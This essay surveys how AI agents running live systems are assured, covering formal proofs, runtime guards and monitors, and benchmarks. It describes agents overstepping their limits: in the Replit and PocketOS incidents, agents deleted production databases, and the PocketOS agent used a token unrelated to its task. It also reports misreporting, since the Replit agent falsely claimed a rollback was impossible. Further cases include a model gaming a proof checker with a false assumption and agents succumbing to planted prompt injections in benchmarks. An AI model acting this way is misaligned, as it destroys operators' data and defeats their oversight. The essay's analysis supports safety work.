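Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply this engineering tradition to AI. Because engineers can't yet work out in detail how a learned model operates, they have to test it from outside, with random inputs and deliberate attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such testing gives very low confidence. They don't think developers can reach the reliability of critical systems by applying everyday methods more carefully. They also warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when the same AI repeats it on a vast scale, which is a reason to demand more evidence about a widely used agent than about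 any one engineer.

### Proving the code that an AI wrote

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Such a proof can cover every input that the specification allows, not just the inputs that someone tested.

For a long time, such proofs took a great deal of work. The one Klein and colleagues described in *seL4* (2009), for an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years. There was also little evidence about how well proofs held up in use, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) later reported 16 bugs in three verified systems, including some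 that could crash servers or return wrong results to users. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The study found none in the main protocols the proofs covered, so the proofs had worked, but they covered less than a user might have supposed.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, but no person has to read it because a conventional program checks every step. People still did much of the design and wrote the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor, on which the proof depends.

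Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of several listed errors, regardless of the order in which its processors work. The theorem also covers power failures and the restarts that follow. But it doesn't require the system to print anything, so a computer that froze would satisfy it. This omission matters a lot for an online service, because in many outages the service fails to respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program spying on another.

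Other work from 2026 suggests that xv6 isn't an isolated success. Hickey (2026, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*) directed a small group of AI agents that took five weeks to go from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design ready for manufacture. No human reviewed the proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent wrote complete proofs without the specialised search software that earlier systems used, and outperformed those systems.

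An agent rewarded for passing a proof checker may find a way around it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites a model that learned to insert a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. The checking software can also be wrong. Many verification tools turn a program into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which searches for a counterexample. If the solver finds none, a person has nothing to inspect. Philipp had AI agents build checkers that accept such a result only with a step-by-step certificate, and the project found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

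One of the project's own checkers also had a gap, because its proof didn't yet cover which verdict it printed. A deliberately altered version that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof therefore passed verification. Philipp's agents closed that gap. A rule also stops them from editing a specification once reviewers have approved it, but Philipp notes that this can just as easily preserve a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on AI-written security software, similarly found that the prover missed some defects, which were caught only by weaker checks such as testing the software with other implementations and having people review the specifications.

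The aviation record suggests that most of the remaining failures will come from flawed specifications. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that didn't address a hazard, such as the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor. If this is right, formally proving that the software met its requirements would have prevented none of these accidents.

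The AWS outage of October 2025 is a more favourable case for proof. Engineers could have specified that no copy of the address program may replace a newer plan with an older one, and trying to prove this would probably have exposed the outdated check. But the long recovery involved a system that couldn't clear its own backlog, and the xv6 theorem doesn't cover this kind of failure to make progress.

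### Rivelli's case for mediated control

The case for mediated control, in which AI only writes the controlling program, becomes stronger as proofs become easier to produce. Rivelli begins his defence of it by pointing out that hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants make people follow checklists and other fixed procedures because fatigue, stress and bias make human judgement unreliable. Language models are unreliable too, partly because they usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones. Rivelli finds it paradoxical to take discretion away from people because they are unreliable and then give it to a language model. He would use the model's inventiveness to design algorithms and let people decide whether to deploy them, ideally through democratic institutions.

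Under his conditions, the AI must write its program in separate modules that people can test one at a time, and must document the reasons for its design. People must test the program thoroughly, formally prove the most critical parts correct where they can, and monitor the program as it runs.

Rivelli argues that a model too unreliable to control a power station can still be used to write the control program, because people can test and correct a program before using it. He offers no guarantee that an AI won't deceive its users and seize control anyway, but argues that an AI confined to designing algorithms has fewer ways to do so.

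He concedes more to the objection that fixed rules may be too inflexible for very complex systems. Operators may then have to use neural networks, and he suggests hybrids in which an ordinary algorithm runs the core system while AI interprets inputs or detects anomalies. This is a serious limitation for on-call work. If the ordinary program handles only the faults its designers foresaw, an engineer still has to get up at night for the rest, and will have had less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

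Rivelli's argument also relies too heavily on the contrast between deterministic programs and probabilistic models. He acknowledges that some simple deterministic programs are unpredictable, because the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. An operator can make a language model much more repeatable by always taking its most likely next word, but this doesn't make its decisions any easier to check. The real advantage of an ordinary program is that people can state a property they care about and check it before the program is used on the live system.

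### Proving the guard around an agent

An operator who wants an agent to improvise can verify the guard instead of the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this where checking a result is easier than producing it. A reactor's protection system, for example, needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, not a detailed model of the core.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex, high-performing controller that engineers can't fully verify, a simpler one that they can, and a rule for switching between them. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each step, the switching program calculates which states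 the system could reach if the complex controller acted for one more interval. If all of them are inside the recoverable region, the complex controller may act. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The safety proof works by induction. The system starts in the recoverable region, and every step that the switching program permits leaves it there. If no such step is available, the simple controller can still keep the system safe, by the definition of the region. The complex controller could be an AI agent or even a random number generator, because the proof doesn't depend on how it chooses its actions.

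It depends on an accurate model of how the system responds, measurements with known error bounds, and a simple controller that is safe. In software operations, there may be no such controller. A rollback can serve as one after a bad release, but no controller can restore the only copy of a database once it is deleted, so the guard has to refuse the deletion. Refusing all changes isn't safe either if an outage is getting worse.

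Some safety rules concern the order of actions. Engineers often write these in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, and the plan is safe if the resulting sequence of actions and states satisfies a formula in this logic. For example, the rule that an agent may not delete a database before a backup has succeeded is

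(¬delete) W backup

Here ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. A monitor can enforce this with two states. It starts in "no backup", where it blocks every deletion. When a backup succeeds, it moves to "backed up" and allows deletions from then on.

This formula is flawed because one successful backup permits all later deletions, even of data that users added after the backup. A better rule would require a new backup after each change to the data, and another rule would have to protect the backup itself.

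Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated English into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a valid translation with the wrong meaning is dangerous even if it is rare, because the monitor will then enforce the wrong rule. They found that monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. The evidence is thin, and they gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty.

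### A guard for five groups of servers

Suppose five groups of servers can each handle 100 units of traffic, and the load is 380 units. An agent tries to remove groups it has diagnosed as faulty. The guard's only rule is that the remaining capacity must be at least as large as the load, so it allows the agent to remove one group, which leaves 400 units, but not two, which would leave 300. Engineers could easily prove that the guard follows this rule for any number of groups and any load reading.

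If the load reading is out of date and the true load is 420, the guard still compares the remaining capacity of 400 with the reading of 380 and allows the removal. This leaves four groups with 20 units more than they can handle. The proof is still correct because it only covered the guard's behavior relative to the reading.

Engineers can improve the rule by accounting for the age of the reading. If the load never grows by more than 10 units a minute, a reading of 380 from four minutes ago means a true load of at most 380 + 4 × 10 = 420. The guard then blocks the removal of even one group. The new guarantee depends on the assumed growth limit, which a sudden rush of users could exceed. The stricter guard will also block the removal of a faulty group when the load is still 380, which could prolong an outage.

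Another problem arises if two agents ask to remove different groups at the same moment. The guard might check both requests while all five groups are running, approve both, and leave only 300 units. To prevent this, the guard has to complete one removal before checking the next request. The AWS address automation failed in a similar way.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover everything because the necessary information arrives at different times, so they propose three separate layers of checks. A guard can compare a plan with the user's instructions and company policy before it examines the system. It needs up-to-date measurements to determine whether its guarantees hold in the system's current condition, and it can observe the system's response only while the agent is acting. The later guarantees no longer apply outside the conditions that engineers have certified,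 as with the stale load reading.

If each of three layers meets its guarantee 99% of the time, all three do so together at least 97% of the time, even if their failures aren't independent. Over 10,000 actions, that still allows up to 300 failures. A critical system would need each layer to be far more reliable, and the operator would again have to show that reliability by testing or proof.

### What nobody can yet prove about the agent

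Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers can check what a deterministic agent does in each state if it has a limited number of states. This doesn't work for an agent built on a language model, because there are far too many possible inputs and a small change in wording can produce a very different action. The agent also reads its own earlier output, so it may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually carry out essentially the same action.

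A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the specification. "Restore the service without making anything worse" is clear enough to an engineer, but a proof would need a definition of "worse" for every database, customer and connected system. A proof that the agent pages a person whenever a problem exceeds its competence would settle the dispute between Tane and Hochstein, but no one has formally defined the limits of the agent's competence.

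A guard can enforce a cruder rule, such as withdrawing the agent's permissions and paging an engineer after two failed repairs or 15 minutes, whichever comes first. Engineers could prove that the guard does this, because the rule depends only on counts and times. The rule wouldn't stop a disastrous first repair, but it would stop the repeated attempts in Hochstein's scenario.

Bellay and colleagues defend this emphasis on the surrounding system by comparing agents with people. Safety engineers treat human error as unavoidable but manageable, and besides training individuals, they design procedures and equipment that limit the effects of errors. Bellay and colleagues want the same approach for AI agents, though they note that agents' internal workings are often less stable than people's.

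### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers hope to extend proof from programs to the effects of AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of systems with three components. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. The verifier would produce a proof or a numerical limit on the probability of harm.

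Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. In his view, the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model accurately, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon. He also argued that a proof about a physical device would stay valid only if people kept inspecting the device. Littlewood and Strigini had made the underlying point in 1993 that builders of physical structures can allow for errors in their models by making a part stronger than necessary, but software often has no equivalent of strength.

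Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She wrote that the proposal's guarantees are relative to a stated model, so they don't provide certainty about the world. The model can also be deliberately cautious, allowing for more outcomes than will occur. This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect model, although a cautious model also rules out useful actions, as the stricter server guard does.

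Online services are easier to model than human bodies. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing mathematical description of a processor, although they found a mistake in it. Nobody has such a description of a cell. A whole live service is harder to model than a processor because it also includes other companies' systems and its users' behaviour.

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere in AI safety, but they object that it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. It doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis (the search for circumstances that could lead to harm) or confirming that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. They consider these among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process. The server guard has a specification, a simple world model and a check that anyone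 can verify, but someone would have to ask during hazard analysis how old the load reading might be.

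## Experiments with agents and the checks around them

Researchers have to watch agents at work because a proof about a guard doesn't show how the agent behind it will behave. They give an agent real permissions inside a copy of a working environment and record what it does. Some experiments test the agents themselves, and others measure how much difference a guard makes.

### Finished work and unsafe actions

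*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as writing a manual from a folder of documents. Each of the 328 test cases included hostile content planted where the agent might read it, for instance in an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. The content was meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as leaking data or deleting files.

The researchers combined five language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with four harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex). A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations ran every case once, for a total of 6,560 runs.

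For each case, the researchers decided in advance which signals would count as unsafe. After the run, a program searched for them in the agent's messages, commands and files, and in the records of the services it had contacted. A single signal made the run unsafe, and an attempt at a forbidden action counted even if it had no effect. A separate check tested whether the agent had produced the requested work. Agents triggered an unsafe signal in 68.0% of runs. In 66.22% of all runs they triggered a signal and also completed the task, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

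These figures are not an incident rate, because every case contained hostile content. Suppose a fraction q of an agent's real tasks contain such content, and the agent acts unsafely in a fraction r of the others. Its overall rate of unsafe runs is then

0.68q + r(1 − q)

If q is one in 10,000, the first term contributes about one unsafe run in 15,000. Zhou and colleagues measured neither q nor r. They also automated the responses to the harnesses' permission prompts, so no person could refuse a risky step.

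Comparing combinations of model and harness is more useful to an operator. The unsafe share of completed runs ranged from 50% to 93% across combinations, and no harness did best with all five models. A good result for a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

Dantas and colleagues report that none of the 16 agents tested on an earlier benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, scored above 60% on its 2,000 test cases. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the agents scored 68.4% for content safety but only 30.4% for behavioural safety. Agent-SafetyBench and the later benchmark use different cases and scoring, so we can't tell from comparing them whether agents have become safer.

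Agents can also do harm when nobody is trying to trick them. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent harmless computer tasks whose obvious solution might break a safety constraint. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and the other 37.8% unsafely. The researchers added the hazards on purpose, so this isn't an incident rate either, but the test is closer to on-call work, where the danger usually comes from the state of the system rather than an attacker.

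### Repairing faulty cloud systems

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two early benchmarks in which agents repair a running cloud system, mostly injected a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system. Some problems were also too easy to pass. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym* that an agent could clear the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, without fixing the defect.

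SREGym has 90 problems, including faults in hardware and operating systems and failures with several causes. It can add brief, unrelated disturbances to mislead the agent. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with three runs per problem. The table gives their success rates without these disturbances for older faults (34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench) and new ones (13 problems with kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack).

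| Agent and model | Older faults: repaired | Older faults: diagnosed and repaired | New faults: repaired | New faults: diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 60.8% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 41.0% | 15.4% |

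The remaining 43 problems resemble the older ones and gave similar results. Agents often repaired a new fault without correctly explaining it. Claude Code repaired the new faults in 74.4% of runs, but both repaired and correctly diagnosed them in only 28.2%. For an engineer on call, a repair without a full explanation is often good enough for the time being. The exact percentages are unreliable, though, because there were only 13 new problems. When Clark and colleagues added the disturbances, which should have made the task harder, the share of runs in which Claude Code both repaired and correctly diagnosed the fault rose from 28.2% to 48.7%.

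The agents' mistakes on particular faults are more informative. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk. Other problems involved overloads that continue after their trigger has gone, much like the backlog that AWS's server manager couldn't clear in October 2025. The agents usually found the trigger in the application, but none identified both causes that together kept the overload going. These problems are close to the complex incidents that worry Hochstein.

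In SREGym, an agent is told there is a problem and works on it until it submits an answer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead left agents in charge of a system for about 90 minutes and injected around 60 faults during the first hour. About six faults were active at once on average, and each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. The agents started work every two minutes and had to find the faults from a stream of alerts.

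The best of the ten methods fixed only 2.4% of the faults in time, and it was a fixed script that used no language model. The best AI agent fixed 2.3%. But Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load heavier than in a normal hour, and they chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. One agent repaired 0.6% of the faults in the main test but half of the faults in easier runs, which had five faults that stayed until the end. No human engineers took the test, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

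### Harmful repairs and handovers

The failure-mode argument depends on what happens when a repair fails. Clark and colleagues report success rates, times and computing costs, so a failed repair that made the fault worse counts the same as one that changed nothing.

Tian and colleagues did check whether agents caused harm. They counted actions on services outside the area the incident affected, which made up 22% of one agent's actions with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna. No agent attempted an operation that the benchmark forbids outright, such as deleting the whole test environment. They also compared the number of failed or slow user requests with the number in a run where nobody attempted a repair. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users worse off than doing nothing. The worst combination led to 50% more failed or slow requests, and the best led to 23% fewer.

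The measurement is noisy, which weakens what looks like direct evidence for the failure-mode argument. One agent made no changes to the system and came out 7% better than the run without repairs. Another made only five changes in three runs and came out 24% worse. The agent with the worst result made 68 changes, nearly half of them to services without an active fault, but another agent with almost the same record did 8% better than no repair. Tian and colleagues had only one no-repair run for each comparison. Several runs would have shown how much the total varies by chance.

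The evidence on whether agents stop when a problem is beyond their ability is also mixed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Hochstein fears this kind of persistence, but Stratus eventually repaired 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. Unlike some agents, it can also undo a failed attempt before trying again. In SRE-Marathon, agents facing more faults mostly wrote more incident reports and made few additional changes. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the guard rejected. It then tried the correct repair, a rollback, only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault.

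Neither benchmark lets an agent hand over to a person. None of the 19 tools in SRE-Marathon pages anyone, and an agent in SREGym finishes by declaring that its repair is complete. An agent that sensibly gave up would therefore score no better than one that kept making useless changes, so these tests can't settle the disagreement between Tane and Hochstein.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) has a more suitable scoring system, although it covers ordinary requests rather than outages. An agent passes if it completes the task safely, or if it stops and asks the user before doing anything harmful. It must also avoid harm in all five attempts at a task, so an agent that is safe in 95% of independent attempts would pass only about 77% of tasks (0.95⁵).

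### What three guards achieved

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested a guard whose rules each name an event, a condition and a response. One rule for a simulated household robot applies whenever the robot is about to pour a liquid. The guard stops the robot if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop.

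With the guard, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, compared with up to 79% without it, depending on the type of hazard. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it finished about 7% fewer of them. The guard added a delay of a few milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the guard's rules after reading descriptions of the hazards in the test. When they had a language model write the rules from a small set of examples, the rules caught only 71% of the household hazards.

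The second guard, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), starts from a rule in English, such as one forbidding an agent to email anyone outside the company. A language model turns the rule into a short program and a set of formal conditions, and a verifier proves that the program meets them. In the tests, agents faced planted instructions and similar attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, the guard cut the share of successful attacks from 49.9% to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 89.0% to 85.1%. With the other three models, the share of tasks completed rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, because the attacks had been disrupting the agents' work.

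Miculicich and colleagues describe the check during operation as lightweight, but it uses a language model to extract the facts that the rule needs from the agent's proposed action. This usually takes much longer than a few milliseconds. The proof doesn't cover the extraction, so the verified program can reach the wrong decision if the model extracts the wrong facts.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a backup before a deletion. A solver checks each action against the rules as the model writes it, and the model backtracks if the action would break one. Agent-C raised average compliance among leading commercial models from 80.56% to 100%. The solver must run at every step, so longer tasks need more checking.

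The same paper tested AgentSpec as a competitor and measured 82.27% compliance, well below the perfect result in the household test. A guard's score depends on the rules and tasks that the experimenters choose. Even 100% compliance is incomplete evidence by itself, because an agent that does nothing also breaks no rules about the order of its actions.

### Reading safety and completion together

Miculicich and colleagues tested a version of VeriGuard that ended the task whenever it detected an attack. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks, because every task in the test contained an attack. A guard that refused every action would get the same scores. Another version blocked only the suspicious tool call and asked the agent to make a new plan. It also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

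A safety evaluation should therefore also report how many tasks the agent completes, preferably in a single figure that combines safety and completion. Dantas and colleagues define the safe success rate as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule, so an agent whose guard blocks everything scores zero.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the guard reduced completed tasks by about 4 percentage points but raised safe successes by at least 35. Without the guard, the agent completed 89.0% of its tasks, but attacks succeeded in 49.9% of runs, so at most 50.1% could have been safe successes. With the guard, none of the attacks tested succeeded, so all of the 85.1% of tasks it completed were safe successes.

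Some guards do less well. In OSGuard, the best guard reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% of tasks, but safe success stayed at 62.2%. The remaining 4.5% of tasks went unfinished, so the guard prevented some harm but did not help the agent complete more tasks safely.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a much worse result on tasks that involve transactions with customers. According to Dantas and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents went on to other unsafe actions. The checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study. By contrast, in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a few short checks on the agent's actions and the state of a database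 improved both safety and task success. The actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. A guard's effect on task success thus depends largely on what the agent does after being blocked.

Monitors also raise false alarms, and tests with a large share of dangerous runs understate this problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose a monitor with that false alarm rate catches every dangerous run. In a test with 500 dangerous runs and 500 harmless ones, it also stops about 147 harmless runs, which may be acceptable. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs are dangerous, it stops those 10 and about 290 harmless ones. An on-call agent's work is probably more like the second case, and each false alarm during an outage could delay a repair.

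### From test systems to live ones

These experiments test some of the five premises much better than others. They barely test the first, that large systems reach states nobody foresaw, because the experimenters chose every fault and wrote down the correct answer in advance. SREGym comes closest because it includes new faults that older benchmarks left out. The guards also depend on foresight. The household robot's perfect safety record shows that AgentSpec reliably enforces a suitable rule, but an operator still has to think of the rule before the accident.

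The experiments give some support to the second premise, that capable controllers are hard to predict. In SRE-Marathon, one agent running the same model on the same application scored between 7.3 and 20.1 out of 100 across three schedules of faults. Part of that spread must come from the faults, because some schedules were harder than others. AgentS4D is better evidence because every combination of model and harness faced the same cases, and their results still differed widely.

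The guard experiments bear most directly on the third premise, the agent's permission to change the system. They show that a guard can prevent most or all of the harmful actions its rules describe, sometimes with little loss of completed work. This helps an operator who can list the dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, but it helps less when an action's safety depends on when it is taken.

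The tests are also shorter than live operation. SREGym stops an agent after 30 minutes, while a live agent may work for months on a system that keeps changing. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most safety tests make the hazard the only task in a session. A working agent may finish many ordinary tasks before it meets a hazard, and the paper introduces a test that varies the number of those tasks.

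VeriGuard's tests used models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, and SREGym's used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All of these have stronger successors that can probably repair more faults, so the success rates in these papers are likely to be too low for today's best agents. It is much less clear whether newer models are also better at recognising faults they can't repair. That ability is the fourth premise, and the repair benchmarks give agents no way to demonstrate it.

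The repair experiments involved no people, so they provide no evidence on the fifth premise, that engineers arrive late to a harder problem. Researchers could test it fairly easily by letting an agent try and fail to repair a fault, handing the system to engineers, and comparing their repair time with that of engineers who started on the same fault before any repair attempt.

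## Cases in which AI agents damaged live systems

Agents have also damaged live systems, and three cases are public in enough detail to reconstruct. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In December 2025, an AWS service stopped working for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. No independent authority has published an investigation of any of them. The evidence comes from angry customers, companies defending their products and, for Kiro, anonymous employees who spoke to a newspaper.

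### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs an application from a plain-English description. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had a file of standing instructions to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. During the freeze, the agent ran a database command that wiped the live data. Fortune reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

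The agent had direct access to the live database, so those instructions were the only safeguard. SaaStr admits that Lemkin's team never expected the test and live versions to share a database. The team had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried to freeze changes again on July 20 and complained that the agent broke the freeze within seconds.

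Lemkin got the data back with a rollback, as he reported on July 19. The agent had falsely told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work. According to heise, the application was a demo but contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The Stack was less sympathetic, calling the application a "pet project" and pointing out that Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes. It noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts. Without them, outsiders can't tell what else the agent had read before it ran the command.

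Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes a separate live database for published applications.

### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, failed for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines and settings the program ran on.

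Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. A second person would normally approve such a change, but the engineers involved hadn't required that approval. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outage small but "entirely foreseeable".

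Amazon answered the next day that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

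Neither account mentions lost data, and Amazon says its storage and database services kept working, so the known harm was downtime. Neither explains why recovery took 13 hours. The reason matters for the failure-mode argument because 13 hours is a long time to rebuild an environment that an agent had judged safe to delete.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the disruption hadn't affected any AWS service that customers use, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Nobody has published enough about that event to analyse it.

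### Two explanations of one outage

Amazon and the newspaper's sources can both be right about Kiro. The outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and a decision to delete. Amazon's explanation is about the role, and the employees' is about the decision. In its published statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon is also right that an engineer could have made the same change by hand. Amazon engineers caused the 2017 S3 outage without any help from AI. But an engineer might have been less likely than an agent to make this change. Suppose, for illustration, that roles are too broad in one task out of 100, and that with such a role an engineer makes a disastrous deletion once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000. Overall, the engineer then causes one outage per million tasks and the agent one per 100,000. The broad role is at fault in every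 one of these outages, but using an agent makes them ten times as frequent.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has not published how many changes agents and engineers each made, or how many in each group were harmful, so the two rates can't be compared. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the tool's reputation. Some employees who spoke to the newspaper doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, and the company was closely tracking whether developers used them.

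If the role was the only cause, Amazon should correct overly broad roles for everyone and can treat agents like any other tool. If the agent's decision also contributed, an agent shouldn't inherit an engineer's permissions at all. Companies give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust them to know when a deletion is a bad idea, and an agent doesn't necessarily have that judgement. In the example above, making broad roles ten times rarer would reduce the agent's outage rate to the engineer's original rate.

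Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense under either explanation. An agent covered by the rule no longer has direct control of those systems.

A similar disagreement arose in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon blamed user error for an incident involving AI, although an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Such disputes also affect counts of AI failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the Kiro outage, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause.

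### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's system, when its credentials didn't match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

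Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but this didn't apply to requests sent directly by programs. The same request also appeared to delete the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

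Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment did exist. But Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

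On Saturday, Crane thought three months of data were gone, because his newest usable backup was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote his now-famous post at this point, and it describes the loss as possibly permanent.

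Railway recovered the data that weekend from separate disaster backups at another site, which Crane hadn't known existed. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all of its data back. It and its customers still suffered a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work.

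### What the agents wrote afterwards

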